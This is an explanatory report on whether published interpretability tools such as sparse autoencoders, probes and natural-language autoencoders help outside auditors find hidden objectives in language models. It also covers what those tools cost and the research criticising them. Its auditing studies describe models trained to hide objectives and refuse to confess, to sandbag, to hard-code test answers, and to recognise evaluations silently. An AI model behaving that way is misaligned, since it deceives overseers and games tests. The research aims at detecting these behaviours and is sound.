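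The reported measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The initial training reaches about 0.3 or 0.4, and the full training reaches between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To test whether the text reflects what the model is doing, the researchers edited it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and ran the original and edited versions through the rebuilding model. They then added the difference between the two outputs to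 Opus's activations. About half the time, Opus ended the line with the new rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden-objective game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the invented documents, and in the main test the auditor could not search the training data. The auditor found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA, and Anthropic reports that it succeeded less than 3% of the time without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found passages about known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

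This is better evidence than the original game that activations themselves can reveal a hidden objective, but the success rate is low. Ten independent runs with a 12% chance each would have about a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰), and the auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones. The researchers also knew where to apply the NLA, which an outsider would not. They applied it just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained at a point two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Because both halves of the NLA were copies of the target model, they had also indirectly learned from the invented documents.

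Access to training data remained valuable. When the auditor could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it did well without the NLA, and adding the NLA didn't help. When it could search all the training data, it did worse, because it spent most of its effort on the later stages, where it expected to find the cause. In that case, adding the NLA helped.

NLAs have also revealed problems that nobody planted. During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and when they searched it, they found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Opus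 reported the correct sum, 491, without mentioning that a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

Interpretability tools can also help auditors find out whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each reply by Opus 4.6 and counted the reply as test-aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary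 conversations on Claude's website.

No one can check these figures against what the model represents, so the researchers tested whether they changed as expected. The figures fell, or at least did not rise, when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. They also rose and fell as the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. The percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but 26% isn't an estimate of how often the model recognised a test. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, because the measure samples only 50 tokens of a long reply. NLA descriptions also contain many false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across tokens.

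### Does a published dictionary add anything?

Probes and NLAs show that activations can help an auditor. Neither tool requires a published dictionary, so they don't show that publishing one helps. Two studies from 2026 tested published dictionaries more directly.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The SAE was the one Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B, so the auditor was in much the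 same position as someone who downloads an SAE for an open-weight model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
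| The three techniques above without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need activations, but they required an auditor to write prompts outside the usual chat format, which an ordinary chat service may not allow. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The same was true of the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into scores for possible next words. The most useful internal tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering based on prompts that had drawn out confessions.

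Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, which penalised any mention of the hidden behaviour, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training produces flaws more like real hidden ones.

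The SAE did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one of these models, the auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either of two tools that need no activations.

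Part of the problem was the auditor's poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is now well behind the best models, so a stronger one might make better use of the same SAE.

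Dictionaries can also look better in hindsight. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. SAEs and probes showed promise, but only when the researchers tried them after the game, already knowing the answers. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence that either tool would have helped the team win.

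In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool reveals from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as breaking a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70. Some copies learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some gave no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the copy's other decisions.

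Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the decisions already seen, and V is the model's own explanation. I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond what the auditor can learn from D, V and X. If W adds none, the accuracy gain is zero. If I is 0.02 (in nats, a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

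The auditor's average accuracy was as follows.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with Gemma Scope transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

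When the model's explanations of its behavior were accurate, asking for them worked best. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that, in clinical models with planted gender and race biases, the success of black-box audits was closely correlated (0.79) with how often the model's output stated the bias. When the explanation was false or missing, relevance patching helped most. This method refines the use of gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. It requires access to the model's internals but not a dictionary.

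The published SAEs and transcoders gave no reliable benefit in any of the three settings. Zhong and colleagues investigated why and found that gradient methods identified which facts the rule depended on with an AUROC above 0.79, while SAE features did no better than chance. The features mostly represented what the input was about, but the auditor needed to know which parts of it determined the decision. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor and discarded SAE features, among other ideas. The models were small and the rules artificial, so a dictionary might do better on flaws that involve a recognisable concept, as it did with AI regulation.

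Neither study tested a dictionary trained on the data that instilled the hidden behaviour. Anthropic's agents had such a dictionary in the hidden-objective game, and it helped them win. Usually only the developer of a closed model has the data needed to train one.

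## Could auditors build their own tools?

Outside groups can train interpretability tools for any model whose weights are public, and several have. The cost depends mainly on how much of the model the tools cover. Training a dictionary for one layer can take a few hours on a single chip, but building a suite for every layer is a large engineering project, so the economic case for release depends on the suites.

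### What a full suite costs

Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Lieberum and colleagues. The comparison leaves out the computing power used to run the larger model whose outputs Gemma 2 9B learned from. If a production model cost $100 million to train, tools at the same ratio would cost $15 million, which is probably more than most auditors can afford.

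Activations also take up a lot of space. Lieberum and colleagues saved activations for 8 billion tokens at each point they studied, which took about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They recorded three points in each of that model's 42 layers, for about 12 pebibytes. Other models and some longer runs brought the total to about 20 pebibytes. They stored the activations so they could train several SAEs on them. Storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them.

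For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained more than one trillion parameters. Tools that span several layers take especially large amounts of computation to train. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one, with a separate set of decoder weights for each pair of layers. Ten layers make 55 pairs and twenty make 210, so doubling the layers nearly quadruples the decoder weights. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping calculations for inactive features and by building the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones, but they still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

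### What an auditor can afford

Training a single tool takes far less compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, each on about 500 million tokens, in about 60 hours on two GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours per SAE. Larger dictionaries and more text require more compute. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has entries took 116 GPU-hours for one layer of a small Qwen model and 352 for one layer of another. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports using 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours for all its published results, mostly to train transcoders and save activations.

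If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, that last budget comes to at most $3,600. Training the 2,000 or so SAEs in Gemma Scope at 12 GPU-hours each would take 24,000 GPU-hours and cost $72,000. But Lieberum and colleagues used roughly three to ten times as much text for each one, so the computing for a comparable suite would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before storage and staff. A government institute could pay that, but a small non-profit would struggle, especially if it had to pay again for each new model.

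An auditor can save money by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on less text, depending on what it wants to claim. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on three models, with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its best level with far less than the full amount of text, but the features kept becoming more reproducible as the amount increased. An SAE trained on less text may therefore reconstruct activations well and still be a poor basis for claiming that a model has a particular feature.

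For many questions, an auditor doesn't need a dictionary and can use a probe, which takes far fewer resources. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors that did well with only 100 transcripts. Auditors can also adapt an existing SAE, as McDougall and colleagues did for the chat versions of Gemma 3. *Domain-specific SAEs* compares ways of covering a specialised subject. Further training of a general SAE, or training a new one directly on the subject's text, best preserved the model's performance on that text. A separate specialised SAE found rarer features, which human judges rated more highly in a blind test, so an auditor searching for something unusual might prefer that approach.

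### An outside toolmaker

Goodfire has built tools for models that other companies made. In January 2025, it published SAEs for layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It trained them on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Another group, Sheshadri and colleagues, later used the 70B SAE in auditing experiments.

Goodfire's later *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for one layer of a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which is open-weight and has a trillion parameters. Training the SAE required activations for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken about a year. The engineers modified SGLang, a program for serving models to many users at once, to copy activations to disk without delaying the model. This raised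 the speed to 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, and ten such machines could finish in six hours.

That is 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at the price assumed above. The figure covers one layer and excludes the cost of training the SAE and the engineers' salaries. Still, it suggests that lack of access, more than model size, keeps outsiders from inspecting the largest commercial models.

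### What shared infrastructure saves

Auditors of an open-weight model can also avoid much of the work by using shared services. Neuronpedia hosts more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data. Users can search 50 million features and other directions by label, or run their own text through a model to see which features fire. Neuronpedia reports that it also maintains SAELens, a library for training SAEs, so auditors don't have to write their own training code. The website's code has been open source since March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

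Running the model is often the slow part. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the software that Neuronpedia uses to read and change activations while a model runs. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, it processes text more than 40 times as fast as Transformers, a widely used library. It uses the same 34 names for points inside every supported model, so an auditor can reuse code across models. Lin's team also compared its outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models and found errors in some of them. Such checks matter in an audit because a bug could easily be mistaken for a finding about the model.

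The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service funded by the National Science Foundation, lets researchers experiment on large models without hosting them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and a library called NNsight turns it into a list of operations. NDIF runs these on a model already loaded on its machines and sends back only the values the researcher asked to keep. Many people can use one copy of the model at the same time without interfering with each other. In the team's tests, for models of 3 billion parameters or more, using the remote service was faster than loading the model afresh.

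This helps because outsiders have mostly studied weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. Better open models were available by then, so the team suspects engineering difficulties were part of the reason. NDIF now offers Llama 3.1 405B, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. It doesn't offer closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the same design without revealing their parameters.

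### The developer's choices

So a published suite is worth perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars to an auditor. But if the company under audit published it, the auditor inherits that company's decisions about training text, layers, labels and what to leave out. A company's dictionary is an approach that the company has picked, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria, not just validate the company's approaches.

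The labels are the easiest to replace. An auditor who has the activations can have a language model write new ones for well under a cent per feature, according to EleutherAI's figures. Neuronpedia has done this for Goodfire's 70B SAE, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one feature ["provide harmful output"](Neuronpedia).

The text used to train an SAE has larger effects. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes SAEs for a small Qwen chat model. Earlier research had found a direction in such models that controls whether they refuse a request. SAEs trained on web text failed to represent that direction with a few clear features, but one trained on the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M did much better. An auditor who had only the web-text SAEs might have concluded that the model had no distinct refusal mechanism. A developer could cause this kind of gap unintentionally by training SAEs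 on whatever text was available.

The choice of layers takes the most work to undo, because covering a new layer means collecting new activations and training a new tool. It can also determine the result, as it did for the NLAs in the hidden-objective game.

Developers may deliberately leave features out of the tools they release, and for good reasons. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 8B SAE and 3.5% from its 70B SAE before releasing them. The removed features included some that never fired and some that were harmful, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Features for harmful content are among the features a safety auditor would most want, and Goodfire invites safety researchers to request them.

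An auditor with activations has some chance of noticing a gap in the developer's dictionary. If the developer deletes the contract-law direction, (0.6, 0.8), from the earlier toy dictionary, the activation (1.3, 1.6) triggers (0, 1) instead, at strength 1.6, and the reconstruction is (0, 1.6). The squared error rises from 0.0064 to 1.69, or from 0.15% of the activation's squared length to about 40%. Unusually large errors on one subject would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but they wouldn't show what was missing or why, since dictionaries built in good faith also have gaps.

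### Making the tools more independent

The easiest remedy is to publish the training recipe along with the weights. Google DeepMind published much of the recipe for both Gemma Scope suites, giving the layers, settings and amounts of text. For the base models, however, it said only that the text came from the same distribution as Gemma's own training data, which outsiders can't reproduce exactly. The prompts for the chat versions of Gemma 3 were public, so outsiders could repeat that work much more closely. A recipe lets auditors see which subjects the developer neglected, but they have to trust that it is accurate unless they can retrain something.

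Auditors could retrain a sample of the developer's sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On an open-weight model, training SAEs for a few layers would take tens or hundreds of GPU-hours. The new features would probably not all match the developer's, but that would not be evidence of tampering. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs differing only in their random starting values shared as few as 30% of their features. Auditors would learn more by training an SAE on text they chose, such as conversations about the risk under investigation, and checking whether it reveals anything the developer's version missed. On a closed model, the developer would have to supply billions of tokens' worth of activations or let the auditor's code run on its machines.

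The remaining option is to pay an independent toolmaker. It would have less reason than the developer to make the model look safe, but auditors would still depend on someone else's decisions. For example, Goodfire offered its feature labels through its own online service, but a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* states that its SAE interface and API have closed. Funding can also compromise a toolmaker's independence. Neuronpedia's supporters include Anthropic as well as several philanthropic funds. Auditors who rely on developers run a similar risk of losing support. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that Google DeepMind's team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

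Auditors of open-weight models seem to get the best value from using a published suite with a full recipe and training a few tools themselves. They keep most of the savings from not training every tool, and they can test the choices most likely to hide something. For closed models, the auditor's right to choose the text and layers matters more than who writes the training code.

Auditors have emphasized access to models more than receiving a developer's dictionary. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, expects that rigorous tests of the most dangerous systems will probably need white-box techniques, and wants outside evaluators to run them. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a non-profit that audits models for developers and governments, co-wrote a more detailed proposal. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and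 colleagues, 2025) asks the US government for sustained funding for services such as NDIF, dedicated computing power for interpretability research, and technical standards that would let outsiders study a model's internal calculations without copying its weights. Bau and McGrath had a stake in the outcome, since Bau directs NDIF and McGrath heads research at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work.

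## What have outsiders learned from the released tools?

Outside researchers began testing Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), within months of its release in July 2024. They found that simpler methods often beat its features at recognising a concept or steering a model towards it. Later studies traced part of the gap to bad labels and a poor choice of features. Supporters of releasing such tools hope for this kind of correction. But some of the most serious criticisms of SAEs came from researchers who trained their own, and the main rival approach of 2026, reading a model's neurons directly, doesn't need released SAEs.

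### Released features against simpler methods

The best-known test is Stanford's *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 of Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each labelled concept, a language model wrote passages that express it. The researchers added passages that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense. They then tested whether each method could recognise the concept in new passages and make Gemma bring it into replies to ordinary instructions.

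For the steering test, a judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so a method can't win with replies that repeat the concept but ignore the question.

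| Method | Recognising concepts (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, takes the average activation on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as a direction. With 144 examples per concept, it beat SAE features at both tasks. Counting words did nearly as well at recognition, though Wu and colleagues note that it relies on quirks of machine-written text.

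The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing a feature by its published label gave an AUROC of 0.695, while choosing one with labelled examples gave 0.917. So the dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but a user who trusted the labels would have picked a worse one. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor result is partly due to the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. However, choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering.

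Probing studies had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) initially thought SAEs were promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier.

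In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about its own technique. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better and took little compute. The team cited this result and parallel work when it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Google DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The two decisions are compatible, because in all these tests researchers had examples of what they wanted to detect, and a dictionary might still help a researcher who has no examples. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

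### Bad labels or bad features?

The SAEs and the test were both public, so other researchers could look for the cause of the poor steering scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues had often steered with the wrong kind of feature. Some features mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both.

To find the ones that affect writing, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure how far the best-placed of those tokens rises:

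output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, Gemma wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair. The tokens that activate this feature most strongly include none of the words it promotes.

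Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B with only the features that passed a threshold.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features, as Arad and colleagues ran it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

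The filter accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement came before any filtering, from other differences between the two set-ups. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, whereas LoRA and prompting were tested on every concept.

In a second reply a year later, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They recorded how often each Gemma Scope feature fired in each post, matched features to the tags they best predicted, and kept up to 50 pairs per forum. Prompting still steered Gemma 2 9B better, but on several forums these features did about as well as LoRA had in the original test.

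Jørgensen and Hansen also reran the original test on 100 randomly chosen features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got results largely consistent with the earlier ones. So the low scores were accurate for a typical published label. The new scores come from features the researchers had selected for a close match, so they don't show that most of the dictionary is as good. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so both the labels and the choice of features mattered.

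Steering matters even to auditors who never intend to steer a production model, because it can test a feature's label. If amplifying a feature labelled "contract law" makes the model write about contract law, that is stronger evidence for the label than a list of passages that activate the feature.

### How to tell a better dictionary

Developers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations with few active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this measure predicts anything users care about. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, added some from Gemma Scope, and scored them on eight measures, including how well single features match known concepts and how well a user can remove one concept without disturbing others.

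Good reconstruction did not reliably predict how well an SAE did on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, reconstructed slightly worse than some other types but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had clearer individual features, but for most SAE types they were worse at separating concepts.

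A feature's label can look right even when the feature misses some cases, and feature absorption is one cause. A dictionary of features can use one fewer active feature by folding a general concept into a specific one. If a "pig" feature already implies "mammal", the "mammal" feature can stay inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses the rest for no apparent reason. Its label would look right in almost every example a person checked.

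Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 and said in its announcement that the method fixed certain flaws in the original suite. This is the clearest case of research on released tools influencing a later release. The research was only loosely "outside", though, because Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic supervised the work on SAEBench.

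The benchmark needed correcting too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, one of the benchmark's co-authors, audited six of its measures. He ran each five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any variation was noise. The most stable measure varied by 0.2%. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether disabling a few features disrupts one concept but not others, varied by 23% at one common setting.

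Chanin also tracked four new SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. On two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, scores fell during training when the test disabled 500 features, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He concluded that nobody should use either measure to evaluate SAEs. Both were new in SAEBench and among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best, so the case for those SAEs is now weaker.

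### Do the features belong to the model?

All these tests assume that a dictionary describes something in the model. Paulo and Belrose cast doubt on that when they found only a 30% overlap between SAEs with different random starting values. The SAEs disagreed across three models, two datasets and several SAE types. An older type was more stable than TopK, a leading type that keeps only the strongest few features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

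In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They found that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these models from trained ones. One likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which words it received, so a feature can activate on one word without the model having any concept of what the word means. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in the feature's label, though the result also doesn't show that trained models' features are meaningless.

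*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a famous brain-scanning experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance. Like SAEs, probes and some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative and to report its uncertainty.

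Synthetic data allows a more direct test because researchers know which features it contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in such data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, so this figure can't be assumed to hold for Gemma Scope.

### Replicating circuit tracing

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can try the method on other models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions. The accompanying releases, listed in Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), included open cross-layer transcoders and the code to train more. Neuronpedia also added steering to its web tool, so users can draw a graph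 and then test it by changing the features. Anthropic researchers took part, so the work was more a joint effort than an independent check.

Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism in GPT-2 that other researchers had already worked out by different means. The model can complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and a 2023 study had identified the parts responsible. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire found that cross-layer transcoders revealed interesting structure with limited human guidance, which supports Anthropic's claims for them. Goodfire also saw hints that sparse tools of this kind may differ in how they break a mechanism into parts, so two auditors using different tools could draw different diagrams of the same computation.

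Outside groups have also improved the method and code that Anthropic published, without access to Claude. The original method does not explain how attention patterns form, but Neuronpedia now hosts a version by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that traces attention as well. *circuit-tracer* also accepts a type of transcoder that researchers at Meta trained.

### Features or neurons?

By then, some researchers doubted that they needed a dictionary. Paulo and colleagues had already argued for replacing SAEs with transcoders, and Arora and colleagues showed that circuit tracing can work on a model's own neurons. Arora and Wu had also led the steering test in which SAEs performed poorly.

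Researchers had turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, and that OpenAI researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in a project the same year. Working with newer models and better tools, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, have one main function, and that another 7% or so have two related functions.

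On this account, many odd combinations result from growth. In one example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those letters are never adjacent. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts.

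In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues examined one open mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the "expert" blocks used for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations.

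The outside check by inneratom-ai, published 18 days later, allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Tigges and colleagues had also left intact an expert that runs on every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept in their model from about 8% to about 18%.

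Anthropic returned to neuron research in November 2026 through its fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the neurons behind a fact usually represent concepts related to it, even when the fact is spread across many of them. In their second article, they report that neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. Comparing each neuron in a retrained model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Trained classifiers were usually still better for detection.

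The choice of unit therefore seems to depend on the job. All of this evidence comes from open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the large developers knows whether the techniques work on models whose architecture is secret, though some of the work probably carries over.

### Which corrections needed a release?

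The studies differ a good deal in what they required.

| Finding | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Published labels are often a poor guide to a feature | Gemma Scope SAEs and Neuronpedia's labels |
| Better labels and selection recover much of the lost steering | Gemma Scope SAEs and a public test |
| Good reconstruction doesn't ensure a useful dictionary | Mostly SAEs they trained themselves, plus Gemma Scope |
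| SAEs with different starting values find different features | SAEs they trained themselves on public models |
| Automated scores don't separate trained models from random ones | SAEs applied to random models |
| Cross-layer transcoders can find structure in a known mechanism | A published method and a public model |
| Many neurons are readable without a dictionary | Public model weights |

Only the findings about labels and steering depended heavily on a developer's trained tools. Other researchers could have trained their own SAEs and compared them with simple methods, but a defender of SAEs could then have blamed poor training. Wu and colleagues made that defence much harder by using what they considered the best SAEs available for Gemma. Because the tools were public, Arad and colleagues, and then Jørgensen and Hansen, could also dispute the result using the same SAEs.

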